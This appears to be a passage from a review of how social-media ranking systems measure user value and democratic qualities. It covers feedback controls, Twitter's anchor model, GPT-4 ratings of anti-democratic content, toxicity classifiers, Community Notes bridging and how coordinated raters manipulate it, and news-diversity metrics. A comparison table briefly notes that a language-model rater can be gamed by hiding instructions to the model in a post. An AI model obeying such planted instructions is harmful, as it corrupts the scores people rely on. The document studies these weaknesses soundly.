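On Meta's platforms, the default strongly affected how many people used a setting that hides the number of likes. When people had to switch it on, 0.72% did. When Meta switched it on for them, 35% left it on. The setting changes how a post looks rather than where it ranks, but defaults probably matter for ranking controls too. If the two groups were alike, about a third of people keep whichever default they are given, so an untouched setting is weak evidence of what a user wants. Nearly two-thirds changed the setting when likes were hidden by default, which suggests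 that people will use a control if they notice it and care. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold with measures such as prompts and more visible buttons.

People who do use controls provide a lot of information. Facebook found in 2022 that people gave negative feedback, such as clicking the cross on a post, only about 0.5% as often as positive reactions. Yet when it trained a model to predict this feedback and used the predictions in ranking, survey scores for "worth your time" rose by 3.3% and scores for "leads to useful political discussions" by 4.3%. "Viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. Clicking the cross is informative partly because it has no social purpose, whereas people may like a friend's post to be kind. Meta has noticed that some users like a post and then ask to see fewer posts like it. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* lists the likelihood of such a request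 among the predictions that Meta uses to rank videos.

But people can use controls for political purposes. A 2019 study of Twitter users, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that some people reported tweets to help their own accounts or causes. Platforms respond by limiting how much reports count, or by giving users trust scores so that reports from people who often file false ones count for less.

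Users can sometimes help others by trying to steer their feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence what others saw. Its mathematical model has a majority with popular tastes and a minority whose tastes the system has too little data to learn. If enough of the majority deliberately engage with a niche item, the system starts recommending it to the minority, which benefits them without making the majority's recommendations worse. If the majority overdo it, the system misclassifies them as members of the minority. A platform that discards all coordinated feedback would therefore block some helpful campaigns as well as harmful ones.

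### Requests in plain language

Since late 2025, companies have begun to let people describe what they want. Instagram began testing a list of editable topics for its short videos in October 2025 and extended it to the main feed in June 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). In February, Threads introduced a tool that responded to public posts beginning "Dear Algo". A private version followed in June, with requests that last one, three or seven days, according to *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian overview of such tools. In October, Facebook added a chatbot prompt. Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when someone marks a post as interesting or not (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). The answers could show what someone means by "posts like this", which a survey question may leave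 open.

A language model can help a recommender act on such requests. In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), the model reads a request, such as one for a particular kind of film, and simulates how the user would judge individual items. The recommender uses these judgements both to gather candidates and to rank them. Nineteen users of the film site Letterboxd felt more in control and more satisfied with this system than with traditional controls.

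X's head of product has doubted that people can express their preferences in this way, and *Bonsai* (2025), a study of feeds that users define in writing, partly supports him. Some participants expressed subtle wishes well, but others struggled to name their interests, and several wanted to point to examples instead. One was uneasy about writing rules for which news to see, though they accepted that an ordinary feed creates an echo chamber anyway. *PILOT* (Feng et al., 2025) notes that plain language spares people from writing formal rules, but they still have to work out what they want and check whether they got it.

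Companies also decide which requests their controls accept. *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) points out that when Instagram's control reached the main feed, users could ask for more posts about a topic but not for more posts from the accounts they follow. Data from the control therefore won't show that someone wants to see more of their friends.

### A statistical model of hidden value

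Few people answer surveys or use controls, while behavioural data covers everyone but is an ambiguous sign of what they value. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) uses a rare but clear signal to interpret the common, ambiguous ones. It applies this method to notifications that Twitter sent to millions of users about tweets they might like.

They assume that each notification either has value for its recipient (V = 1) or doesn't (V = 0). Nobody can observe V, but Twitter can observe whether people click, like, reply, watch a video or press "See less often". This last action is the anchor, A, the one behaviour whose relation to value the designer specifies in advance. They assume that nobody presses "See less often" on something they value, so P(V = 1 | A = 1) = 0. The aim is to find P(V = 1 | behaviour), the probability that someone values a notification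 given everything that person did with it.

This requires three assumptions about the anchor:

1. Whatever else someone has done, their chance of pressing the button depends on whether they value the notification.
2. Pressing the button doesn't cause any of the other actions. Its probability therefore depends only on value and on the few actions that lead up to it, such as clicking to read the tweet.
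3. Once someone has pressed the button, those earlier actions reveal nothing more about value.

To illustrate the calculation with invented counts, suppose Twitter sends 10,000 notifications. Users click on 4,000 of them and like 1,000 of the tweets they open. They press "See less often" 140 times, including 100 times after a click. In five of those 100 cases, the user had also liked the tweet.

The designer assumes that half of the notifications, 5,000, have value. To estimate how often people click on worthless ones, the designer uses another batch that Twitter sent at random and assumes that none of those had value. People clicked on 20% of that batch, so they clicked on about 1,000 of the 5,000 worthless notifications in the main batch. All 100 button presses that followed a click must have come from these 1,000, so a person who clicks on a worthless notification has a 10% chance of pressing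 the button.

Now take the 1,000 liked tweets, and let *U* be the number without value and *W* the number with value:

pressed: 5 = 0.10 × U + 0 × W

did not press: 995 = 0.90 × U + 1 × W

The first equation gives *U* = 50 and the second *W* = 950, so a like indicates value with 95% probability. For clicks, the probability is 3,000 out of 4,000, or 75%. The full method does the same for every combination of actions, by writing the four coefficients as a matrix and multiplying the observed counts by its inverse. The first assumption guarantees that the inverse exists. It would not exist if people pressed the button equally often whether or not they valued something, because the presses would then carry no information about value.

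The estimate depends heavily on which actions the designer treats as leading up to the button. Suppose the designer overlooks that people press it more often after clicking. The 140 presses from 5,000 worthless notifications then give a uniform rate of 2.8%, and at that rate the 100 presses after clicks imply 3,571 worthless clicks. The designer would conclude that a click indicates value with a probability of only 11%. Milli, Belli and Hardt ran into this problem with the real data.

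| Action | P(V = 1), ignoring that clicks lead to presses | P(V = 1), full model |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watch a video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Click on a link | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Reply | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Like | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweet | 0.72 | 0.96 |

An even simpler model, which assumed that all actions were unrelated once value was known, gave a "probability" of −99.74 for people who turned off notifications. A designer who sees an impossible number can at least tell that an assumption is false.

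Several of the inputs are guesses. The researchers assumed, without measuring either, that 50% of notifications have value and that people never press "See less often" on something they value. Their boldest guess is that no randomly sent notification has any value. If a fifth of them did, the counts in the example would put the probability that a click indicates value at 92% instead of 75%, almost as high as for a like. The comparison with random notifications also treats the algorithm's higher click rate as evidence of value. As Milli, Belli and Hardt acknowledge, an algorithm that had learned to attract clicks on notifications without value would raise the click rate too, and the model would then overestimate how strongly clicks indicate value.

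A measure that is supposed to differ from engagement can't be tested against engagement, so they took five kinds of evidence from the American handbook on psychological and educational testing. These largely overlap with Jacobs and Wallach's kinds of validity. They tested only one, whether the parts of the model relate to one another as expected. The full model passed, since it rated likes above clicks and treated every action except opting out as a sign of value.

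Using "See less often" as the anchor is a modest test of value, because anything that doesn't put people off tends to count as valuable. In the model, a reply has a 93% probability of indicating value, yet Epstein and colleagues later found almost no connection between what people reply to on X and the values they hold. The two studies define value differently, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But people who enjoy an argument, or can't resist one, have little reason to press "See less often".

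### Value, noise and gaming

Even a company that knew how well each action reflected value shouldn't set its ranking weights by that alone. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, consider two other properties: how accurately the platform can predict the action, and how hard it is for authors to provoke it artificially. In their model, two authors compete for the top place in one user's feed, and one has the better item. The weights that most often put the better item first are

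weight of action *j* ∝ VFⱼ / σⱼ²

VFⱼ, the "value-faithfulness" of the action, is how much more likely the user is to take it on the better item than on the worse one, and σⱼ² is the variance of the platform's prediction errors. Suppose value-faithfulness is 0.3 for likes and 0.1 for clicks, but the error variance is 0.06 for likes, which are rare, and 0.01 for clicks. The formula then gives a weight of 5 for likes and 10 for clicks, so clicks get twice the weight even though they are only a third as faithful to value.

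Gaming doesn't appear in the formula because both authors put the same effort into provoking clicks, so their efforts cancel out and the user sees the same order as before. The authors still lose the time they spent on misleading headlines, so the best weights for authors favour actions that are hard to provoke. The incentive to manipulate is strongest when predictions are moderately noisy, because manipulation hardly changes which author ranks higher when predictions are very noisy or very exact.

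The result for users assumes that both authors need the same effort to attract clicks and that this effort does nothing to improve the item. A page that reposts copied material can probably attract clicks with less effort than a local newspaper can. Their efforts would then no longer cancel out, and a company would have reason to give easily gamed actions less weight for readers' sake as well.

Milli, Pierson and Garg tested the formula on links shared on Facebook in 2017, using a dataset of about 70 million links. They treated a "love" reaction as the standard of value and measured the faithfulness of the other reactions by their correlation with it. They used each month's weights to rank the next month's links. By this standard, the formula produced more value than either weights based on faithfulness alone or Facebook's own weights, which counted every emoji reaction as five likes. It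 also put less misinformation and more links to reputable websites at the top. The gain in value depends on the decision to equate value with "love" reactions, but fact-checkers and experts rated accuracy and quality independently. No reader saw the new rankings, so the test can't show how readers or authors would have responded.

### Benefit to the reader and to everyone else

Predicted survey answers, controls and the anchor model all estimate whether a post is good for the person who sees it. What is good for that person overlaps with what is good for the public. Ranking by "worth your time" reduced views of misinformation, and ranking by predicted dislikes reduced inflammatory posts, presumably because readers found many of these posts tiresome.

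What users value diverges from the public interest when readers don't notice a harm or don't bear it. Someone who believes a false rumour may be satisfied with the post and has no reason to ask for fewer like it, while the rumour's victim may never receive the survey. Readers may also reject posts that people in a democracy need to see. For example, the experimental feed that followed readers' stated preferences removed tweets by their political opponents.

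A company can ask users about the public interest directly, as Facebook did when it asked whether posts were "good for the world", but each answer is one reader's opinion of a post they have already seen. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) suggests a daily ballot in which users choose temporary priorities for everyone, such as more local news. This would ask people about their community as well as their own feed. But even if a town voted for local news every day, the ranking system would still need a way to distinguish posts that inform residents from posts that only mention the town.

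## Scoring posts for democratic qualities

A ranking system needs a score for every post that doesn't depend on who is reading, so that it can distinguish posts that inform a town from posts that only mention it. Political scientists have long studied related qualities, such as hostility between parties and respect for elections, but they mostly measure them by questioning people. To score a post, engineers can ask a language model to rate it, train a classifier on the judgements of paid raters, or check whether people who usually disagree with each other approve of it.

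### From a survey scale to instructions for a model

*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) starts from a survey scale of anti-democratic attitudes that other researchers had used in a study of 32,059 people. The scale has eight parts: dislike of the other party's supporters, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of people in general, reluctance to mix with the other side, and scepticism about facts that favour that side. One question asks people whether their party should refuse to accept an election it has lost.

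A post has no attitudes, so Jia and colleagues rated how far each post would promote these attitudes in its readers. Used this way, the scale predicts a post's effect on other people instead of measuring the attitudes of the person answering, as it does in a survey.

Raters gave each post 1, 2 or 3 points on each part, for a total between 8 and 24. On dislike of the other side, for example, they looked for partisan name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post with neither got 1 point, a post with one got 2, and a post with both got 3. Two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts this way. Their agreement was 0.895 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

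The researchers then turned the same rules into instructions for GPT-4. They refined the wording on about half of the posts and tested it on the other 200, where GPT-4's totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human raters' totals. Agreement on the separate parts ranged from 0.81 for dislike of the other side to roughly zero for undemocratic practices. The human raters found no support for undemocratic practices in 99% of the test posts and rated them 1. GPT-4's rating differed from theirs in 27.5% of cases, so it must have given a 2 or a 3 to more than 50 posts that they had rated 1.

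The instructions probably explain this. Under them, any post with name-calling or emotional language received a 2, even if it supported nothing undemocratic. A post received a 3 only if it supported undemocratic practices and also contained both name-calling and emotional language. A calm, polite argument for ignoring an election result fits none of the three ratings. The score therefore partly measures tone, which is a poor guide to what a post proposes. These errors hardly affected the totals in January 2023, when the posts were written, but they could matter much more in the weeks after a disputed election.

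The first of two experiments involved 1,380 American partisans, and all but a control group of 202 read 60 political posts. People whose feed put the posts with the worst human ratings at the bottom felt about 5 degrees less hostile to the other party, on a scale of 0 to 100, than people whose feed put the most popular posts first. In the second experiment, with 558 people, GPT-4's ratings worked about as well as the human ones. Neither ranking significantly changed how long people spent on the feed. But in the first experiment a chronological feed reduced hostility just as much, and none of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices. GPT-4 can evidently replace two trained raters for this purpose, but it is less clear that ranking by the eight-part scale achieves anything that dropping engagement ranking would not.

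### Letting users weight the values

Jia and colleagues applied one set of values to everybody, whereas the system in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) lets each user decide how much the feed should favour or avoid each of 19 basic values. The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and include caring and dominance. As in Epstein and colleagues' study of X, a language model labels each post for these values. The system then combines the labels with the user's weights into a score, much as X combines predicted actions with ranking weights.

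The researchers tested this on people's own X feeds. In one experiment, they set the weights for 141 people using a questionnaire about each person's values. In the other, 250 people adjusted the weights themselves and watched their feeds change. Participants then saw two versions of their feed, one ranked by values and one by X, and had to say which was which. They could tell them apart, although this became harder as they adjusted more values at once.

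The two rankings had little in common. Across 188 feeds, their average correlation was 0.06 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. This means they put a pair of posts in the same order only about 53% of the time.

If a user recognises the new feed, that is good evidence that the weights have an effect, but the labels could still be wrong. A model that mistook every cheerful post for a caring one might still produce a recognisable feed. Personal weights also serve the user first. Users are free to turn dominance up and caring down, and if a million people did so, they might get what they asked for while public debate got worse. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite danger, that a platform or government could set the weights centrally and impose its values on everyone.

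### How far to trust a model's ratings

Researchers usually test a language model's ratings by comparing them with human ones. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable*, point out that this tests only convergent validity, and tests it poorly if the human ratings are unreliable. In one of their examples, from research on automatic summaries, three papers compared language models with the same set of human ratings for fluency, but only one gave its model the definition that the human raters had used. In other studies they review, models often departed from the stated definition of a criterion and mixed up separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance. GPT-4 may have similarly mixed up undemocratic practices and angry language, though in that case the instructions encouraged it.

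Newer models will probably follow instructions more closely than GPT-4 did, but that won't help much if people disagree about the concept. The two people whose ratings GPT-4 reproduced had also written the rating rules, so their close agreement with each other is weak evidence that most voters would agree with them. It would be a stronger test to have Democrats and Republicans rate the same posts, then report the model's agreement with each group separately.

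### Toxicity classifiers and the end of Perspective

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit has offered since 2017. It takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the *New York Times* used it to moderate comments.

The service will run until 31 December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen as AI has advanced. The company stopped accepting new requests in February and will not help users move to a replacement.

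*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service and concludes that it was never fit for the central role it acquired. Its first criticism concerns the definition of toxicity. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave the discussion, but the people who labelled the training data could apply the label for either reason alone. It is also doubtful that toxic comments make people leave, since Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that people spent less time on Facebook when a filter hid toxic posts.

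Perspective scores a text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. It therefore can't distinguish an insult from a joke between friends or from someone quoting the insult to condemn it. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later researchers found that Perspective too often flags African-American English and slurs that the groups they target have reclaimed, while it misses much of the hatred aimed at those groups. One abusive word scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi. A feed that demotes posts by such a score would make some people's posts less visible because of how they speak. Jigsaw has not documented who labelled the data, so outsiders who measure these biases can't trace their causes.

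People also disagree about what is toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* asked 17,280 people to judge comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. When Perspective gave a comment a 90% likelihood of being toxic, only half of the participants agreed. Adjusting the cut-off to each person's answers made the classifier 86% more accurate on average, so much of its apparent error was disagreement among readers.

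The scores are hard to interpret as probabilities for another reason. Jigsaw scaled them on a set of texts of which half were toxic, and hardly any feed is like that. Suppose that 90% of the texts with a certain score are toxic in such a balanced set, which means odds of 9 to 1. In a feed where only 5% of posts are toxic, the odds for a post with the same score are

9 × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.47

which is a probability of about 32%. This makes no difference if a company sorts posts by toxicity alone, because the order stays the same. It matters as soon as the company removes everything above a cut-off or adds the score to predicted likes and replies.

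Perspective's scores have also changed over time as Jigsaw retrained the model, and researchers had no version numbers to cite. When one team rescored a well-known set of prompts for language models, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, leaving 49% fewer toxic prompts than before. A company that used Perspective to track toxicity in its feed could therefore have reported a large drop even if the feed had stayed the same.

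The alternatives also have weaknesses. Detoxify, the most popular open classifier, was trained on data released by Jigsaw and, according to its documentation, treats swearing as toxic whatever the intention. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name. Some open models have a more flexible definition of harmful content, but the operator then decides what counts as harmful. Hartmann and colleagues found no classifier with both a fixed version and a clear statement of what it measures and where that measure stops applying.

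### Classifiers for constructive traits

Toxicity scores can push bad posts down but don't distinguish thoughtful posts from dull ones. Jigsaw therefore built classifiers for traits that might improve a discussion. Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024), who all worked at Jigsaw, tested three of them in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect*. The three classifiers detect constructive comments, which make specific or well-reasoned points without disrespect; curious comments, which ask questions to understand; and personal stories.

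Between three and ten paid raters read each training comment, and its label was the share who saw the trait in it. The classifiers score a comment with the trait higher than one without it about 86% of the time for constructiveness, 87% for curiosity and 96% for personal stories.

The researchers showed 460 American news readers ten comments on a political opinion piece and ten on a restaurant guide. Some readers saw the comments in the newspaper's order, while others saw those with the highest scores for one of the traits. On the political piece, ranking by constructiveness or curiosity made the comments seem more informative, trustworthy and interesting. Informativeness ratings rose from 2.1 to about 2.7 on a four-point scale. Ranking by personal stories made no difference on this piece, and some readers took the stories as a sign of bias. On the restaurant guide, personal stories made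 the comments seem more informative but curious questions did not, because readers wanted to know where to eat.

A trait can therefore be valuable in one discussion and useless in the next, which is a problem for a platform that wants to give it a single weight. Each ranking in the test also included only ten comments per article, so the results may partly depend on those particular comments.

Jigsaw later added traits such as compassion and reasoning. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used these classifiers to rank real feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. They calculated one score by averaging the constructive traits, then subtracting half the average for divisive rhetoric (such as moral outrage) and half the average for toxicity. Ranking by this score slightly reduced affective polarization, but several of the classifiers did not measure what their names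 suggested. The one for nuance mostly responded to the length of a comment. The one for "severe toxicity" was nearly identical to the one for ordinary toxicity, and those for profanity and flirtation flagged too many constructive posts. Scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation correlated so strongly that the team averaged them into one. The team could find these failures of discriminant validity only by looking at which posts got high scores.

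### Approval from both sides

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, relies on users instead. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. This is a form of bridging, which means favouring items that people on both sides of a divide approve of. Meta has dropped outside fact-checkers for its American users and now has notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads that use the same kind of formula. TikTok and Google have similar systems.

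Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, four of whom work on Community Notes, describe the formula at its core. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give to note *n* as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating across all notes and users. The rater term iᵤ is higher for people who rate generously, and the note term iₙ is higher for notes that people in general find helpful. The viewpoint factors fᵤ and fₙ are positive or negative numbers that place the rater and the note on a single scale. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ. The system receives no information about anyone's politics. It finds the values that come closest to reproducing all the ratings, with a penalty for large values, so people who tend to rate notes alike end up near one another on the scale. X shows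 a note if its note term is above 0.40.

The following made-up example compares two notes. The general mean is 0.3, every rater term is zero, and each rater's viewpoint factor is either +1 or −1. The example leaves out the penalty to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at +1 | 90 people, average rating 1 | 50 people, average rating 0.75 |
| Raters at −1 | 10 people, average rating 0 | 50 people, average rating 0.75 |
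| Plain average of all ratings | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Viewpoint factor fₙ | 0.50 | 0 |
| Note term iₙ | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

For note A, the formula has to satisfy two equations:

1 = 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ

0 = 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ

Adding them gives iₙ = 0.2 and fₙ = 0.5. Note A would have won a simple vote, but the formula attributes most of its high ratings to the viewpoint it shares with its supporters. A shared viewpoint doesn't explain note B's more modest ratings, so the formula attributes them entirely to its note term.

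We can also picture this by plotting a note's ratings against the raters' viewpoints and drawing the straight line that fits best. The slope of the line is fₙ, and iₙ depends on the line's height where the viewpoint is zero. If only the people at +1 had rated note A, many lines would fit equally well. The penalty then tends to split the credit between fₙ and iₙ. If it applies equally to both, iₙ can't exceed 0.35, so unanimous support from one side would still not be enough.

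The formula has only one dimension of disagreement, which in American politics is probably close to left against right. That can be a serious limitation in local disputes. Suppose cyclists love a note about a bike lane and drivers hate it, but both groups include people on the left and the right. The formula would treat the split as random variation around an average rather than a difference in viewpoint, and the note could pass if enough of the raters were cyclists.

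### Coverage, speed and manipulation

Most notes never appear. By late January 2025, volunteers had written 1.85 million of them and submitted 126.9 million ratings. About 60% of the ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9% of the notes had helpful status. Another 4% had been rejected, and 88% were still waiting for more ratings. Some of those notes were presumably bad or unnecessary, so we can't tell from these figures how many misleading posts went without a good note.

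The method is also slow, because a note has to wait for ratings from both sides. X holds some provisionally helpful notes back for longer to collect more ratings. A false post may reach most of its audience in the meantime. Bridging by observed approval is therefore of little use to a feed that must rank a post within minutes of publication.

The formula estimates people's viewpoints only from their ratings, so a group that wants to promote a bad note can have accounts it controls pose as opponents and then agree. Simply flooding the note with support isn't enough. In simulations with real data, Selvam and colleagues looked at notes that scored below the median and had at least ten ratings, and found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of them over the threshold. A "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. If all the existing raters are on one side,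 a low rating from someone further out on that side can tilt the line so that it is higher in the middle.

It may be easier to suppress a good note. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports more than 15,000 simulations in which some raters try to suppress helpful notes. They could block the notes they targeted almost completely if they made up 5% to 20% of raters, depending on how polarized the others were. A coordinated group could do this while leaving other notes largely unaffected. Between 5% and 20% of all volunteer raters would be many people, but perhaps only a few would be needed to block notes on an obscure subject, which fewer people rate.

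Both sets of simulations concern only the central formula. X has other safeguards, such as looking for groups of accounts that rate together, and Selvam and colleagues say it has added defences against the kind of false consensus they found. X publishes its code and ratings, which helps would-be manipulators but also made it possible for outside researchers to do this work.

### Bland posts and majority views

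A platform could also rank posts using the principle that Community Notes applies to notes. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, one team replaced posts about politics and social issues with others that both parties were likely to value. The team had no ratings from the two sides, so it had a language model, GPT-4o mini, estimate how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post, on a scale from 1 to 5. A post's bridging score was the lower of the two estimates, and it had to be at least 3. This is much faster than waiting for people on both sides to approve a post, but it relies on a model's estimates instead of people's ratings, and the team did not systematically check whether those estimates were accurate.

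Critics can object that such a ranking will favour posts that offend nobody. A photo of a puppy would rank above a report on police violence, and an accurate post would score poorly if one side disliked what it said. Posts that both sides like can also harm a third group. If most Democrats and most Republicans dislike a small religious minority, a post that insults its members could get an excellent bridging score, while a post in which those members complain about the insult could get a poor one.

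Stray and colleagues reply that the aim is to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it or enforce consensus. A platform can apply bridging only within political posts, as this team did, so that news doesn't compete with posts about puppies. It can also make the bridging score one term among several, so that a divisive but important report can still rank highly. The worry about majorities is also partly mistaken, because Note A in the example had nine supporters for every opponent and still failed. An ordinary count of likes would have put it first.

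The reply is convincing about majorities on one side of the main divide, but it does little for people who are a minority on both sides, or for facts that one side rejects. A platform would need some other rule to protect them. There is little evidence on blandness. The team's ranking was the only one of five in the experiment that reduced the time people spent on X. That would fit the blandness objection, but people may also have spent less time there because they missed the posts the ranking removed.

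### Comparing the methods

| | Language-model rating | Trained classifier | Observed bridging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the judgement | The people who write the instructions, and indirectly those who trained the model | Paid raters, following the company's definition | Volunteers, under a formula and threshold that the company sets |
| Main threat to validity | The model may confuse tone with substance | The classifier may respond to dialect, length or particular words | Both sides may approve of something false or unfair |
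| Cost | Little to set up, but the model has to read every post | Thousands of labelled examples, then very little per post | Many free ratings and a long wait for each item |
| Easiest way to game it | Rewrite the post, or hide instructions to the model in it | Rewrite the post to avoid words that lower its score | Coordinate accounts that appear to disagree |

Engineers can combine the methods to save time and money. Every ranking in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had to return its results within half a second, so one team had GPT-4o rate a stock of posts in advance and used a small, fast classifier to choose which posts in a live feed to replace. Jia and colleagues suggest training a small model to imitate a large one's ratings, which would be cheaper but copy the large one's mistakes.

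Whether rewriting a post counts as gaming depends on what the score is for. If a politician stops insulting opponents to rank higher, a platform that wanted civil debate has succeeded. But a platform that wanted to protect elections has been fooled if the politician still calls for the other party's votes to be thrown out, just more politely. Polite wording is less likely to hide such a proposal from the people whose votes are at stake, which is probably the best argument for asking both sides.

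None of these scores is a good measure of how much a post informs people. A toxicity classifier would demote the bike-lane quarrel for its insults and give it no credit for mentioning Tuesday's vote. All three methods also score posts one at a time, so a feed of posts that all score well could still omit half of the argument about the bike lane.

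## Measuring diversity in news and public-service recommendations

Checking whether a feed has left out one side of an argument requires looking at the whole list. For example, five posts about a bike lane may each be good but all make the same point.

Intra-list diversity, a standard measure of variety in computer science, is the average difference between all pairs of items in a list, for example in their wording. It works for songs and films as well as for news, but it counts a list with a recipe, a football score and a weather forecast as very diverse, even though the list includes no news about the local council. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) calls such measures descriptive and contrasts them with normative measures, which serve a social goal such as including different voices and opinions. A normative measure therefore has to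 start from some idea of what citizens need from the news.

### Four models of democracy

*On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) took such ideas from political theory. It works out what a good recommender would do under liberal, participatory and deliberative theories of democracy, and briefly discusses a fourth, the critical theory. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) treats all four as models that a news organisation can choose between.

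In the liberal model, people know best what they need to read. They have to hear about crises and learn enough to vote, but otherwise they can spend their time on celebrities or cat videos. A liberal recommender follows each person's interests, so a keen cyclist might read about little except bike lanes. Helberger points out that such a filter bubble can also be an "expertise bubble", which is useful in a democracy that relies on experts.

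Under the participatory model, citizens should help run their community, so they need to know about the same issues. A recommender that follows this model would tell every resident about an upcoming local vote, in language that suits them, and would show opinions roughly in proportion to how much support each has in society.

In the deliberative model, people form their opinions by weighing opposing arguments. The recommender gives each side equal space and favours a calm tone. It can still use personal data, but only to find arguments the reader hasn't seen, so it might show the cyclist the shopkeepers' best case against the lane.

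Critical theorists object that calm debate tends to favour people who already have power. A recommender based on their view would promote people the media usually ignore, such as a wheelchair user who can't cross the new lane, and it wouldn't rank them lower for being angry.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't consider any of these models better than the others and leave the choice to each news organisation. The list is also incomplete. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* criticises researchers for neglecting agonism, a school of thought that treats conflict as a lasting part of politics.

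### Five measures of diversity

Vrijenhoek and colleagues translate the models into five measures. A dash means that the model sets no target.

| Measure | What it compares | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Topics and difficulty of the recommendations, against what the user has read before | Close match on both | Close match on difficulty only | – | – |
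| Fragmentation | News events shown to one user, against those shown to others | Large difference | Small difference | Small difference | – |
| Activation | Strength of emotion in the recommendations, against all available articles | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | Shares of different viewpoints, against a chosen reference | – | As in society | Equal | Reversed |
| Alternative voices | Presence of people from minority groups, against all available articles | – | Medium | – | High |

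Fragmentation measures differences in the events people read about, so two residents can read different articles on the same vote without increasing fragmentation. Representation measures what people say in the articles, and a separate metric, alternative voices, covers who those people are.

The first formulas for these measures were hard to compare. Activation ran from −1 to 1, calibration had no upper limit, and most of them ignored the order of the list. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, replaced them with a single formula that compares two distributions. *Q* contains the shares of each viewpoint, topic or event in the recommended list, and *P* contains the shares in the reference. Each recommended article counts in proportion to 1 divided by its rank, since readers are less likely to see articles further down. If *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, the score is

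score = √[H(M) − ½ H(P) − ½ H(Q)], where H(P) = −Σ p · log₂ p

*H* is the entropy of a distribution, which is higher when the shares are more even. The expression inside the square root is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The score is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Suppose a newspaper has published ten articles about the bike lane, six for it and four against. The recommender shows a reader five of them, three for and two against, so the plain shares match the supply exactly. But it puts the three supporting articles first. The weights of the five places are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, which add up to 2.28. The supporting articles have 1.83 of that, or 80%. With *P* at 60% and 40%, *Q* at 80% and 20%, and *M* at 70% and 30%, the score (calculated from the unrounded shares) is

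√(0.8795 − 0.4855 − 0.3580) = √0.0360 ≈ 0.19

Now suppose the recommender moves the two opposing articles to first and third place. The supporting articles then have only 42% of the weight.

| Reference | Shares for and against | Score with supporters in the first three places | Score with opponents in first and third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the supply | 60% and 40% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Equal | 50% and 50% | 0.27 | 0.07 |
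| Reversed | 40% and 60% | 0.36 | 0.01 |

The two lists are about equally good when measured against the supply, but the second is far better when measured against the other references. Neither the formula nor the data can show which row an editor ought to use, so choosing the reference is a value judgement. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) points out that neither high nor low scores are inherently good or bad. For that reason, *D-RDW* (2025), which describes another news recommender, compares its scores with target values.

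The score also doesn't show in which direction a list differs from the supply. The first list differs because it favours the majority, and the second because it favours the minority. An engineer who tried to serve the critical model by increasing the difference from the supply could push the minority even further down the ranking. Reversing the reference and then aiming for a low score, as the 2020 paper proposes, avoids this.

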